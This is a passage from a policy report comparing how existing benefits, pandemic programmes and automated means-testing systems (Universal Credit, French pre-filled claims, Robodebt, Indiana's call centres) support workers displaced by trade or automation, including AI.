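No cash trial has recruited people who had just lost well-paid jobs, but such people have often had to rely on existing benefits. Two well-studied cases are the American areas that lost factory work to Chinese imports and the Dutch firms that automated. In both, benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost wages. During the pandemic the United States replaced far more, but Congress had to create most of the programmes after the layoffs began.

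### American areas exposed to Chinese imports

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, some of which depended on industries that faced a surge of Chinese imports. Weak demand at home could also have hurt those industries, so the researchers used China's sales to eight other countries to isolate the effect of Chinese competition.

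The researchers report each effect per $1,000 of additional Chinese imports per worker over a decade. The average area's exposure rose by almost $2,000. Each $1,000 reduced the share of working-age adults with a job by 0.77 percentage points. About a quarter of the people no longer employed were looking for work, and the rest had stopped looking. The researchers found no clear sign that people moved away. Wages also fell outside manufacturing, probably because former factory workers were competing for jobs in local services while their neighbours had less to spend.

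Altogether, wage income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by about $58 a year per resident, divided as follows.

| Programme | Rise per resident | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits (mainly Medicare and Medicaid) | $18.27 | 32% |
| Social Security pensions | $10.00 | 17% |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 | 15% |
| SSI, TANF and SNAP | $7.20 | 12% |
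| Education and training support | $3.71 | 6% |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 | 6% |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | 0.4% |
| Other transfers | $6.50 | 11% |
| Total | $57.73 | 100% |

The wage figure is per working-age adult, while the transfer figure is per resident, including children and pensioners. About 65% of Americans are of working age, so $58 per resident is roughly $89 per working-age adult, or 16% of the lost wages. Without medical benefits, which pay for treatment but not for rent, the offset falls to about 11%. The estimates for medical benefits, unemployment insurance and Trade Adjustment Assistance are too imprecise to show whether those payments rose at all.

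Unemployment insurance contributed so little partly because it is temporary, while the losses lasted for years. Chinese import competition stopped growing in 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment and income per person were still lower in the exposed areas in 2019. People who needed money for years had to qualify for something else, and the largest American programmes that pay adults indefinitely are for old or disabled people. Autor and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the people who lost employment ended up on disability insurance.

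Many of the people who went onto disability insurance after losing their jobs may have had real health problems that they could manage in their old job but not in a new one. But a recipient who finds a steady job risks losing the payment. With a basic income, they could have taken any work they could manage and kept the payment.

A basic income would look even worse than existing transfers by this measure, because people would already be receiving it and it would not rise when the factory closed. But the taxes they pay to finance it would fall. With a flat tax of 40%, a wage loss of $549 reduces take-home income by $329. A low offset therefore shows that a system insures people poorly against losing a wage, but not how much they have left to live on.

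### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. In the exposed areas it grew faster than any other programme in percentage terms, by about 15% per $1,000 of imports. But it paid only about $2 per resident in 2007, so this growth added just 23 cents each. The programme paid about 64 cents more for every $1,000 in wages these areas lost.

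In the first six years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Workers in service industries could not qualify until 2009.

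Trade Adjustment Assistance gave substantial help to the workers it reached. *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (Department of Labor, 2025) gives averages of $23,000 in income support and $13,000 in training. Equitable Growth describes a 2011 study in which recipients who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not. But the workers who chose training may have been more employable anyway, and older evaluations found little benefit from the programme as a whole. Most people who lost work to imports never received this help, which was the programme's clearest failure.

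The scheme has almost ended. Its legal authority lapsed on 1 July 2022, and the Department of Labor has been unable to approve new groups of workers since then. Only people who had been certified and had lost their jobs before that date can still get help. This excludes people whose group was approved but whose jobs ended later, including about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee. Workers kept filing petitions after the lapse, and 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting by March 2025 for investigations that the department could not carry out.

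The Trump administration wants to close the programme completely. A House bill from March (U.S. House, 2026) would revive it and let a single worker file a petition on behalf of a group.

Officials would find it even harder to establish that AI had caused a layoff, because they have customs records of imports but no public record of which tasks a company has handed over to software.

### Dutch workers at firms that automated

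The Netherlands provides more direct evidence on automation. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey that asks Dutch companies what they spend on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The data cover 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016. Because this spending tends to come in bursts, the researchers looked for years in which automation took up at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs. They then compared people who had worked at those firms for at least three years with similar people at firms that automated later.

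By the fifth year, workers at the automating firms had a 12.5% annual chance of leaving, compared with 8.8% in the control group. Over the five years, they spent about 13 more days out of work and lost about €4,000 in wages, or 10% of one year's earnings. In the journal version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) put the loss at 9%.

This loss is an average over everyone who worked at the firm before it automated, including the many who kept their jobs and lost nothing. If the whole loss fell on one worker in ten, each of them would lose a full year's pay. Daily wages did not clearly fall for those in work, so the loss came mainly from time without a job.

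Benefits replaced about €600 of the €4,000 lost, or 15%, according to the 2020 draft. All of the increase in benefits came from unemployment insurance. Means-tested welfare payments did not rise because, according to Bessen and colleagues, a high share of these workers qualified for the insurance. Dutch social assistance also counts savings and a partner's income, so many of these workers would probably have failed the means test even without the insurance.

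The low figure is surprising, because until 2015 Dutch workers could draw unemployment benefits for up to 38 months. Some people may have resigned before the firm could dismiss them, and people who resign usually cannot claim. Others retired early, and the €600 excludes their pensions. By the fifth year, early retirement was 18% more common than in the control group. Some older people in the areas exposed to Chinese imports also left work by a route open to them because of their age.

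It is unclear how well these results predict the effects of AI. When the researchers repeated the analysis for large purchases of computers, they found no loss of wages or jobs. AI that helps a payroll manager work faster may resemble the computers, while AI that runs the payroll resembles the automated checkout. Also, the Dutch losses fell on long-serving staff, who usually qualify for insurance. Recent hires lost nothing on average, although firms may have chosen them with the new technology in mind.

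### How many unemployed Americans receive insurance

Unemployment insurance reaches about a quarter of unemployed Americans. According to the National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2026), which campaigns for workers' rights, 1.85 million people were receiving state benefits at the end of February 2026. That was equal to 24% of the 7.57 million people unemployed that month.

*Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026) reports that the median state's rate was 23% in 2024, after staying between 30% and 40% for decades. The fifth-lowest state rate was 13% and the fifth-highest was 40%.

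These are not take-up rates, because they include many unemployed people who are not entitled to the benefit, such as those who resigned, are looking for their first job or have used up their weeks. Cramer and Nunn estimate that the share of unemployed people who are eligible has fallen by 5.4 percentage points since 2000, partly because several states now pay for fewer weeks and partly because more people stay unemployed for a long time. The share who receive benefits has fallen by more than nine points, so eligible people have probably also become less likely to claim.

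Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 75% of unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022, and that 55% of those who did not apply thought they were ineligible. The surveys do not show how many of them were right, but critics often cite the 75% figure as evidence that eligible people are not claiming. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, for example, describes the non-applicants as potentially eligible.

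In some states, the number of people drawing benefits has fallen even as unemployment rose. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025, yet the number of recipients fell by 12.8%. In Arkansas, where unemployment also rose, it fell by 26%. In Virginia, by contrast, the number of recipients rose by 27% after large federal layoffs.

People who do receive benefits get an average of $1,015 a month, according to Census Bureau figures for 2024, almost the same as the $1,000 basic income used for comparison above. For a typical recipient, then, the main advantages of a basic income would be that it required no claim and did not run out.

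Researchers have only begun to study how workers exposed to AI use unemployment insurance. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, classified claims by how many tasks in the claimant's old occupation a language model could speed up. Workers from highly exposed occupations filed 30.3% of initial claims in 2023–25, up slightly from 27.8% in 2017–19.

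The researchers take this as evidence against the view that such workers rarely claim. It shows that many of them claim, but not how many lose a job without claiming. In a separate project, *AI and the Future of Work*, the California Policy Lab is studying whether these workers enrol as often as others and whether the payments are adequate. California pays half of previous wages, up to $450 a week, so the payroll manager in the earlier example would get about a third of the old salary there.

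Claims from highly exposed occupations had not surged across California by May 2026, but they rose among college graduates and in the San Francisco Bay Area after the release of ChatGPT and stayed high. Hyman and colleagues warn that AI may not be the main cause, because technology companies were also laying off people they had hired during the pandemic.

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) use an index of how well people in 356 occupations could manage a change of job. They estimate that of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations where people are better placed than average to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative roles, are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs because of factors such as low savings, age, narrow skills or few local openings.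 Women hold 86% of these jobs.

A means test would usually favour a clerk with no savings over a software developer with $100,000 in the bank, as intended. But a clerk whose partner earns a modest wage could still get nothing, like the payroll manager in the earlier example.

### The pandemic: automatic payments and claimed benefits

In 2020 and 2021 the United States tried both approaches at once. It sent money to most of the population without requiring an application, and it greatly expanded unemployment insurance for people who applied.

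The automatic relief payments came in three rounds, of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400 per adult, with additional money for children. The Internal Revenue Service calculated them from past tax returns. The first round had an income test but no work condition. A single person with no children received the full amount on an income of up to $75,000 and nothing on an income above $99,000.

*AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a policy brief for NELP, describes the three parts of expanded unemployment insurance. One programme covered people whom the ordinary rules exclude, such as the self-employed. Another added more weeks of benefits. The third paid everyone on benefits an extra $600 a week, which Congress later cut to $300. The payroll manager would receive $1,228 a week, or 89% of the old salary, if the $600 were added to Illinois's current maximum of $628.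 Many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned at work.

The child tax credit briefly resembled Britain's Child Benefit. For 2021, Congress raised it to $3,000 a year for each child aged 6 to 17 and $3,600 for each younger child, and had half of it paid monthly from July to December. It also dropped the rule that parents needed earnings to get the full credit. A family with children aged four and eight received $550 a month, and the payment continued if a parent lost a job.

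| | Relief payments | Expanded unemployment insurance | Monthly child tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $3,200 per adult over a year | State benefit plus $600 a week, later $300 | $250 or $300 per child |
| How people got it | Mostly automatic | Claim to the state, then regular renewals | Mostly automatic |
| First payments | About two weeks after the law passed | Days to months, depending on the state | Four months after the law passed |
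| Reach | About 160 million payments in the first round | 53 million people | About 36 million families |
| Known or estimated wrong payments | $1.4 billion to dead people in the first round | $100–135 billion in fraud | $1.1 billion |

The relief payments arrived quickly because the tax authority already had bank details for tens of millions of people. President Trump signed the first law on 27 March 2020, and most people with direct deposit had their money by the middle of April. Those who needed a cheque waited longer. In March 2021, one law authorised both the third relief payment and the monthly child credit. The relief payment began to reach bank accounts within about a week because the system for it already existed, but the monthly credit was new, so Congress set its start for July to allow time to prepare.

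Unemployment offices could not keep up. New weekly claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record. Evermore writes that almost every state's computer system crashed in April 2020. States also had to set up new programmes while federal officials were still revising the instructions.

A universal payment that relies on tax records can miss some of the poorest people. The relief payments and the child credit depended on tax returns, which many people with very low incomes don't have to file. The government paid Social Security and SSI recipients from benefit records and set up an online form for others, but in September 2020 the Internal Revenue Service still had to write to about nine million people who had not filed and might be owed money.

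Using old tax returns also delayed help. An accountant who earned $110,000 in 2019 and lost the job in April 2020 could claim the first relief payment only by filing a 2020 return the next year. Congress let people whose income had gone up keep the money, so some of it went to people who did not need it, but nobody was left with an unexpected debt.

Unemployment insurance left some people with debts. In autumn 2020 the Department of Labor told states that self-employed and other newly covered claimants had to give a pandemic-related reason for each week without work. Several states had asked for a reason only once, so they had to contact every such claimant they had paid and count those who did not reply as overpaid, even if the notice had never reached them. In December Congress let states waive these debts.

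Fraud was far more serious in unemployment insurance. The Government Accountability Office later estimated it at between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 12–16% of the $850 billion that Evermore says the programmes paid. Criminal gangs filed claims using stolen identities, and some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the false claims. The programme for the self-employed was especially vulnerable because it at first relied on applicants' own statements, with no employer to contradict them. Inventing a recipient is harder when payments are based on the previous year's tax returns.

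The comparison exaggerates the difference because the figure for relief payments, $1.4 billion or about 0.5% of the first round, counts only money that went to dead people. The tax authority's inspector general found that just over 1% of child credit money went to families who should not have received it, and that about 4.1 million eligible taxpayers did not get payments they were due. Much of the fraud in unemployment insurance also happened because a programme was built in a few weeks. A permanent scheme could check identities and employment records before paying.

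The two largest programmes cost about the same, at roughly $800 billion for relief payments and $850 billion for unemployment insurance. Once it arrived, unemployment insurance was worth much more to someone who had lost a job. It paid an average of $16,000 per recipient, while the relief payments gave each adult at most $3,200. From late March to the end of July 2020, the $600 weekly supplement alone gave a worker without a job $10,200, compared with a relief payment of $1,200. The relief payments, which went to nearly everyone, were quicker and harder to steal than insurance that workers had to claim. But most of the money went to people who still had their wages, and Congress did not raise taxes to recover it from them.

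Congress could let either kind of support lapse. The $600 supplement expired in July 2020 during an argument over whether it discouraged work. A replacement ordered by the president ran out of money in early September, when fewer than half of the states had started paying it. The second relief payment did not come until the end of the year. The monthly child credit stopped after December 2021. Child poverty, on the measure that counts tax credits, rose from 5.2% that year to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic aid also ended.

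### How an AI shock could differ

The pandemic is a poor guide to permanent job loss because most employers wanted their staff back. The economy began to recover in May 2020, and temporary benefits lasted long enough for many people to return to similar work. If AI takes over an occupation, the people who leave it may need longer to find another. They may also be competing with people who lost the same job at other companies that bought the same software.

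Existing benefits have supported people poorly through long spells of unemployment. The automatic extensions of unemployment insurance add only 13 to 20 weeks, and Congress has had to supplement them nine times, according to Equitable Growth. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, many people used up even their extended benefits without finding work. Their household income and spending then fell sharply unless they could move to programmes such as SNAP or TANF.

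Automation may also threaten a different group of workers than Chinese imports did. In the areas exposed to those imports, the employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points among adults who had not gone to college and by 0.42 points among those who had. Disability insurance supported some of those who had not gone to college, and its rules favour people over 50 with little education and no skills they could use in lighter work. A healthy 45-year-old payroll manager would not qualify for it and would be too young for a pension.

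If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, more people will be ineligible for unemployment insurance, as most freelancers already are. The pandemic programme that covered people excluded by the ordinary rules has expired, so Congress would have to pass a new law to help them.

An AI shock could reduce the tax revenue that pays for support just as more people need it. The government borrowed at very low interest rates to fund the pandemic programmes, which lawmakers expected to end within months. Support that lasts for years needs a steady source of revenue, and much American tax revenue comes from wages. On the manager's $72,000 salary, the worker and the employer together pay $11,016 a year in payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, and the worker also pays income tax.

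Other taxes could replace that revenue. If the employer keeps the whole $72,000 as taxable profit, the 21% federal corporate tax brings in $15,120. But the employer will spend some of the saving on software, and may pass some on to customers through lower prices. If the software company earns its profits abroad, or can deduct the cost of new data centres, the government collects less. AI could also make the economy grow enough to raise total revenue, even with lower tax rates on capital than on work.

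Job losses threaten the funding of unemployment insurance more than they threaten general tax revenue, because states finance the insurance mainly through a tax on employers' payrolls. After the Great Recession, many states made benefits less generous because their funds had run low. Prolonged job losses from AI could put states under the same pressure while claims were still rising.

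## Attempts to automate means-testing: automatic awards, income data and AI

A government could use records like those behind the pandemic relief payments to pay a means-tested benefit without requiring a claim. Laid-off workers would get much of the convenience of a basic income, and the government would not have to pay people who still had good salaries. So far, governments have been much better at importing wage data than at paying people who have not claimed.

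### How an automatic award would work

Officials and their software would have to complete five steps.

1. Find the people who may qualify. Officials combine a register of residents with tax and benefit records, and link couples who live together. A self-employed designer may appear only in a tax return filed long after the work dried up. A couple who separate may share an address on the register for months, so someone sleeping on a friend's sofa still seems to have a partner with a salary. Temporary workers can move in and out of eligibility faster than officials update the list.
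2. Import their income. Employers already report wages to the tax authority, often every month. Nobody does this for the self-employed, who have to report their own takings and expenses. Wage records also don't show whether a former partner pays maintenance, and they are incomplete for someone with several short jobs if one employer reports late.
3. Calculate the award. The software applies the rules to income over a fixed period, such as a month. If the designer receives £6,000 in March for three months' work, they look well off in March and penniless in April. When a couple separate, someone has to decide on which day one household became two, and how to divide the support for their children.
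4. Pay. Officials need a current bank account for each person, and a former partner may control the one they have on file. Self-employed people may have to wait until they have reported their income, and people with volatile wages may get the money in the wrong month.
5. Correct mistakes. Later information can show that an award was too high or too low. The self-employed may face the largest corrections, because they often don't know their profit until the year ends. Separated partners may disagree about who should repay a joint debt. People whose wages vary can owe money again and again without having done anything wrong.

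Accurate data would not solve all of these problems, because Universal Credit pays in arrears. Suppose the single British colleague in the earlier example finds temporary work that pays £2,000 after tax in January and again in March, but nothing in February. January's wages reduce the payment due in February to zero, so the colleague has neither wages nor benefit that month. In March they receive £1,025 in benefit on top of £2,000 in wages.

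### Universal Credit's wage feed

Britain has already automated the middle steps for employees. Employers report each person's pay to the tax authority on or before payday, and the Department for Work and Pensions uses the figure to calculate that month's Universal Credit. The benefit therefore adjusts when wages change, and employees don't have to send in payslips.

The best-known error arose when payday fell on a weekend and an employer paid a few days early, so that two monthly salaries could be counted in one assessment month and none in the next. A parent with a work allowance of £400 a month could lose £220 because the allowance for the month without pay went unused. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of four single mothers who had lost money this way, and the government changed the rules so that officials can move a monthly salary to the right month. People paid every four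 weeks still have two paydays in one assessment month each year.

The feed also misses whatever employers don't report. The department still overpays nearly a tenth of Universal Credit, partly because some claimants don't declare savings, partners or self-employed earnings. The feed starts only after someone claims, which may help explain why Popova and colleagues found no lasting rise in take-up while the government was introducing Universal Credit.

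### France's pre-filled claims

France now fills in income details for claimants of two benefits. The RSA is a minimum income for people with little or no money, and the *prime d'activité* tops up low wages. At the end of 2021, more than a third of households entitled to the RSA were not receiving it, according to *Non-recours au RSA* (2026).

Recipients of both benefits have to declare their income every three months. Before the reform, six in ten of these declarations contained an error. A 2026 finance committee report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, explains the new procedure. Employers send a monthly electronic return, and bodies that pay pensions, sick pay or unemployment benefits send a similar one. A national system combines the two, and the benefit office copies the result into the recipient's declaration. The recipient checks it, adds anything missing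 and confirms. Payslips now show the same income figure, so recipients can check the declaration against them.

The procedure went national in March 2025 and covers about 6.4 million recipients. In January 2026, recipients confirmed 96% of declarations without changes, according to *Solidarité à la source, un an après* (2026), a press release from Cnaf, the national family benefits agency. Cnaf takes this as a sign that the data are reliable, but people may also confirm figures they don't understand.

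The corrections that people did make are stronger evidence. Officials checked about 190,000 of them between March and early June 2025 and rejected 88%, according to the French Court of Auditors in a report published by the Senate. During the pilot, people who made mistakes had usually replaced the correct figure with the amount that reached their bank account.

Officials had time to check only about a sixth of the corrections, and accepted most of the others unchecked. One reason to accept corrections is that some groups, such as people employed by private households, more often had real errors to report. Accepting every correction would also cost only about €25 million a year more than rejecting them all.

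The reform should reduce errors much more for people in work than for people without it. In 2024, mistakes in claimants' information that officials had not found after two years came to 24% of spending on the *prime d'activité* and 19.4% of spending on the RSA. Cnaf re-examined 1,800 old cases and estimated that pre-filling would have cut the *prime d'activité* figure by 15 or 16 percentage points, but the RSA figure by only two or three. Nearly a third of RSA recipients have no other income, so there is nothing to pre-fill for them. The estimated reductions are projections, and the first full measurement over two years is not due until February 2028.

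Most of the gain so far has gone to taxpayers. Cnaf estimates that the reform saved almost €1.1 billion in 2025. Other official figures are lower, at €890 million in the Court of Auditors' report and €344 million in the record of an Assemblée nationale committee hearing. Cnaf's figure includes the effect of using older income data as well as that of correcting errors. In the pilot areas, the number of people receiving the *prime d'activité* fell by 1.3% between July and October 2024, while it rose by 1.3% elsewhere. Many of those who lost money had presumably been receiving too much. But a fall in recipients is hardly evidence that the reform has reached people who were entitled to benefits and not receiving them, and the auditors consider it too early to judge the effect on take-up.

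Employers' returns take time to arrive, so payments for April to June now depend on income from December to February instead of January to March. This could hurt people who have just lost a job, because their payments will take a month longer to reflect the loss unless officials disregard the wages that have stopped.

The feed does not include self-employed income. The software also cannot divide the *prime d'activité* between separated parents who share custody, so officials work out each parent's share by hand in a separate file and then force the result into the system.

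Above all, people still have to claim their benefits. The Court of Auditors reports that France does not plan to pay automatically, even when the benefit office has all the income data it needs. The Court cites the general philosophy of French social assistance, gaps in the income data and the need for precise information about each household.

Officials instead use the data to write to people who may qualify. In 2025 Cnaf told nearly 100,000 people who received housing benefit that they might also qualify for the *prime d'activité*. A quarter of them took some step towards claiming within three months, and 10,500 ended up receiving it. Some of the others may not have been entitled, but in an earlier campaign 64% of the people contacted were eligible and only 11% started a claim.

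Personal help worked better. In an evaluation with a control group, French officials invited jobseekers to a meeting to go through all the benefits they might be entitled to. The jobseekers either had low incomes and had just started to claim unemployment benefits, or were about to run out of those benefits. These are the times when a displaced worker most needs to know about other support. In the control group, 15% began to receive the RSA or the *prime d'activité* within six months. Attending a meeting raised this by 7 percentage points, or nearly half.

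Since July 2026, France has also pre-filled first claims, as Cnaf's *RSA et prime d'activité* (2026) announced, but only for people who already receive another benefit from the agency. An accountant who has never claimed anything still has to enter three months of income by hand. In 2024, before the national reform, a new claim for the *prime d'activité* took an average of 24 days, compared with three for a renewal. Software handled 87% of renewals without an official, but only 34% of new claims.

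### Simpler rules in Austria and automatic top-ups in Scotland

The largest improvement in take-up came from a reform that involved little automation. In 2010 and 2011, Austria replaced its regional social assistance with a minimum income benefit that had national standards. *Falling through the social safety net* (Fuchs, Gasior and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of entitled households not receiving support fell from 53% (114,000 households) in 2009 to 30% (73,000) in 2015.

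Austria made claiming easier and more private. People could apply at a district office as well as at the town hall, where the clerk might be a neighbour. But the government also raised the benefit, added health insurance, limited relatives' duty to support a claimant and changed the rules on using up property. Before the reform, homeowners were less likely than other eligible households to claim, perhaps because they feared having to mortgage or sell their homes. Afterwards, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

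The comparison has no control group, so other changes between 2009 and 2015 may have contributed. The estimate also depends on how the researchers handled savings, which their survey barely records. They excluded households with substantial investment income. If they had ignored wealth altogether, non-take-up would have been about 10 percentage points higher in 2009 and 20 points higher in 2015, falling from roughly 63% to 50%. Take-up probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

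Scotland pays some benefits without a claim, mostly by using one benefit as proof of entitlement to another. People on certain low-income benefits get a winter heating payment, carers who receive a carer's benefit get a supplement, and disabled children who receive certain disability payments get help with heating.

The method is cheap and avoids most of the five steps, because officials have already assessed the person. But anyone who doesn't receive the first benefit also misses the automatic payment. If 60% of entitled people claim the main benefit, an automatic top-up can reach no more than 60% of them. The Scottish Government does not publish take-up rates for these automatic payments, so there is no direct measure of their success.

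Scotland still relies on advisers to reach the others. It committed more than £16.9 million to debt, welfare and income advice in 2025–26. The Scottish Government says one fund, which puts advisers in places such as schools and health services, has supported over 13,000 clients since July 2023 and brought them £27 million, or about £2,000 each. Without a control group, it is unclear how much of this they would have claimed anyway.

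### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used income data that did not match the benefit's rules. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. The scheme spread each person's annual earnings evenly over the year. If the average was higher than the earnings a person had reported in any fortnight, the software flagged an overpayment, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

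Someone who was unemployed from July to December and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June would have earned A$26,000 over the Australian tax year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Even if they had correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, the calculation would have made it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for six months. The error was therefore most likely to hurt people whose income had changed sharply, including anyone who had lost or found a job. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in an article for Austaxpolicy that students were also at risk, because their academic year does not match the tax year.

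People had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, because the scheme covered years back to 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found the averaging neither accurate nor lawful. The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, and the inquiry heard that it led to at least three suicides, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

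In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on averaging. The Independent puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded. The scheme was supposed to save about A$1.7 billion. The latest A$475 million in compensation won court approval only in June 2026, so some victims will have waited more than ten years for payment. Payments were due to begin in October, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives March 2027 as the end date for payments to people who chose a fixed sum.

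### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and childcare costs, and the tax authority set the final amount later. If parents lacked documents for a small part of the costs, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also treated many families as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans.

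From 2013, software scored applications by risk and selected some for closer checks. It could give people a higher score for lacking Dutch nationality, a practice the data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. But the software only helped to choose whom to investigate. The ruinous debts came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. Officials had applied that reading before the software existed, and the courts upheld it until 2019.

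The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It offered each wronged parent at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. Officials have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The next coalition planned to stop basing childcare support on parents' income but postponed the change. The change would remove one of the calculations that had created debts, although parents would still have to work to qualify.

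The Dutch case is not unique. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that fraud-detection algorithms in several countries have wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their jobs or went bankrupt.

### Indiana's call centres

Indiana automated the contact between claimants and officials rather than the income calculation. In December 2006 the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF. Each family had previously dealt with its own local caseworker (Wu and Meyer, 2023, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*). Under the new system, staff took separate tasks from a computerised queue, and callers spoke to a different person each time.

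The call centres could not cope. The backlog of documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Claimants could be refused over a single missing document, even if they had sent it, and the refusal letters did not explain what was wrong. In a later court case, the state cited a woman who lost Medicaid because she missed an interview while in hospital with terminal cancer.

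The system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties, so Wu and Meyer could compare them with most of the other counties. After a year, enrolment had fallen by 24% in TANF, 15% in SNAP and 4% in Medicaid. All three programmes lost new applicants at similar rates, but TANF lost existing recipients at a much higher rate. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while people on Medicaid usually renewed once a year. A bad system can do more damage in programmes that require people to provide information more often.

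Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009, ended IBM's contract that December and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower four years later. Evidently, some people who leave a programme because of an administrative failure do not return after officials fix the problem.

### Language models for claimants and officials

Wage feeds and risk scores work with numbers, whereas language models can also read letters, explain rules and draft decisions. A laid-off worker could ask one which benefits to claim, at any hour and in many languages. If the answers are correct, this might help someone who has never dealt with a benefit office.

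Researchers tested how chatbot suggestions affected caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who answered difficult questions about SNAP rules. Without help, the caseworkers got about half right. With suggestions from a highly accurate chatbot, they got about three-quarters right. But incorrect suggestions made them do much worse, especially on questions they would normally have found easy. The researchers controlled how accurate the suggestions were, so the experiment measures how people respond to a good or bad chatbot rather than how good any particular product is. It also did not measure how many clients went on to receive money.

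Systems that help officials make decisions are often said to save time. Nevada hired Google to build a tool that drafts decisions on unemployment insurance appeals from hearing transcripts. State officials predicted that it would cut the writing time from hours to minutes. That would help claimants who are waiting for money, but it saves little time if a referee has to read the whole file to check the draft, and skipping that check can harm claimants. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that British ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system.

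Research on older forms of automation also suggests that the rules matter as much as the software. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2024), a study of US unemployment insurance, found that automation made simpler programmes more accurate but could increase errors in complex ones, according to a summary by the Digital Government Hub. Language models handle complicated text far better than the systems in that study, but they cannot supply a fact that nobody has recorded, such as the date a couple separated.

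If a chatbot's wrong answer leads an ineligible person to apply, an official can still refuse the claim, but if it deters an eligible person from applying, the mistake may never come to light.

### What better administration can and cannot remove

Existing technology could remove most of the forms that employees with simple circumstances have to fill in. It could also get benefits to most eligible people who have complete records but don't claim, but only if the government paid them without waiting for a claim. Britain and France have chosen not to do this for their main working-age benefits. People with missing or complicated records would still need a caseworker.

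Better data would shorten delays but not end them. A benefit that depends on this month's income cannot be final until the month is over. Officials could pay a laid-off worker a provisional amount on the first day, but they would have to recover some of it if the person quickly found work. With a basic income, they would not have to choose between delay and overpayment, because the payment does not depend on wages.

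Even flawless automation would leave the eligibility rules in place. The totals in the earlier comparison of two years without work would also stay the same, because they were already calculated as if people claimed at once and received everything due to them.

Automation could also mean that some of these rules are enforced more strictly. A 2025 British law lets the government require banks to flag benefit recipients whose savings appear to exceed the limit. This helps catch overpayments, but it doesn't help non-claimants whose savings have just fallen below the limit. Automatic wage data lets the government apply the 55% withdrawal rate sooner and more reliably than paper forms do, but workers still keep the same share of each extra pound they earn.

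Household tests and work conditions also require information that most governments lack. Officials can find out who shares an address, but not whether two people live as a couple or whether one gives the other any money. Payroll data can show whether someone worked 80 hours last month, but not whether someone without a job spent the month looking for one.

A government could relax any of these rules, as Austria did with property and family support. More people would then qualify, and the benefit would cost more.

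## Simulations: what replacing benefits with a basic income would cost and change

Officials can estimate fairly well what it costs to relax one rule of a benefit, but the cost of replacing most benefits at once is harder to estimate because nearly every household would gain from some of the changes and lose from others. Economists use microsimulation, which applies the old and new tax and benefit rules to a sample of real households and computes what each would pay and receive. These studies suggest that current spending on benefits would fund only a small basic income. Estimates of the extra cost of a larger one differ, mostly because economists make different assumptions about which benefits would be abolished and which taxes to count.

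### What existing budgets would buy

In *Basic Income as a Policy Option* (2017), the OECD asked how large a basic income Britain, Finland, France and Italy could each afford without spending more overall. In the simulation, each government abolished most benefits for people below pension age, along with the main tax-free allowances, and gave every adult below that age the same amount. The payments came to £230 a month in Britain, €527 in Finland, €456 in France and €158 in Italy. The Finnish and French amounts were about half the poverty line for a single person, the British about a third and the Italian about a fifth.

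In the simulations, people who had received little or nothing under the old rules gained, and people who had received more than the new payment lost. Workers gained less than the full payment, because much of it only replaced the tax allowance they lost. Poverty would have risen in Britain, where means-tested benefits concentrate money on people with low incomes.

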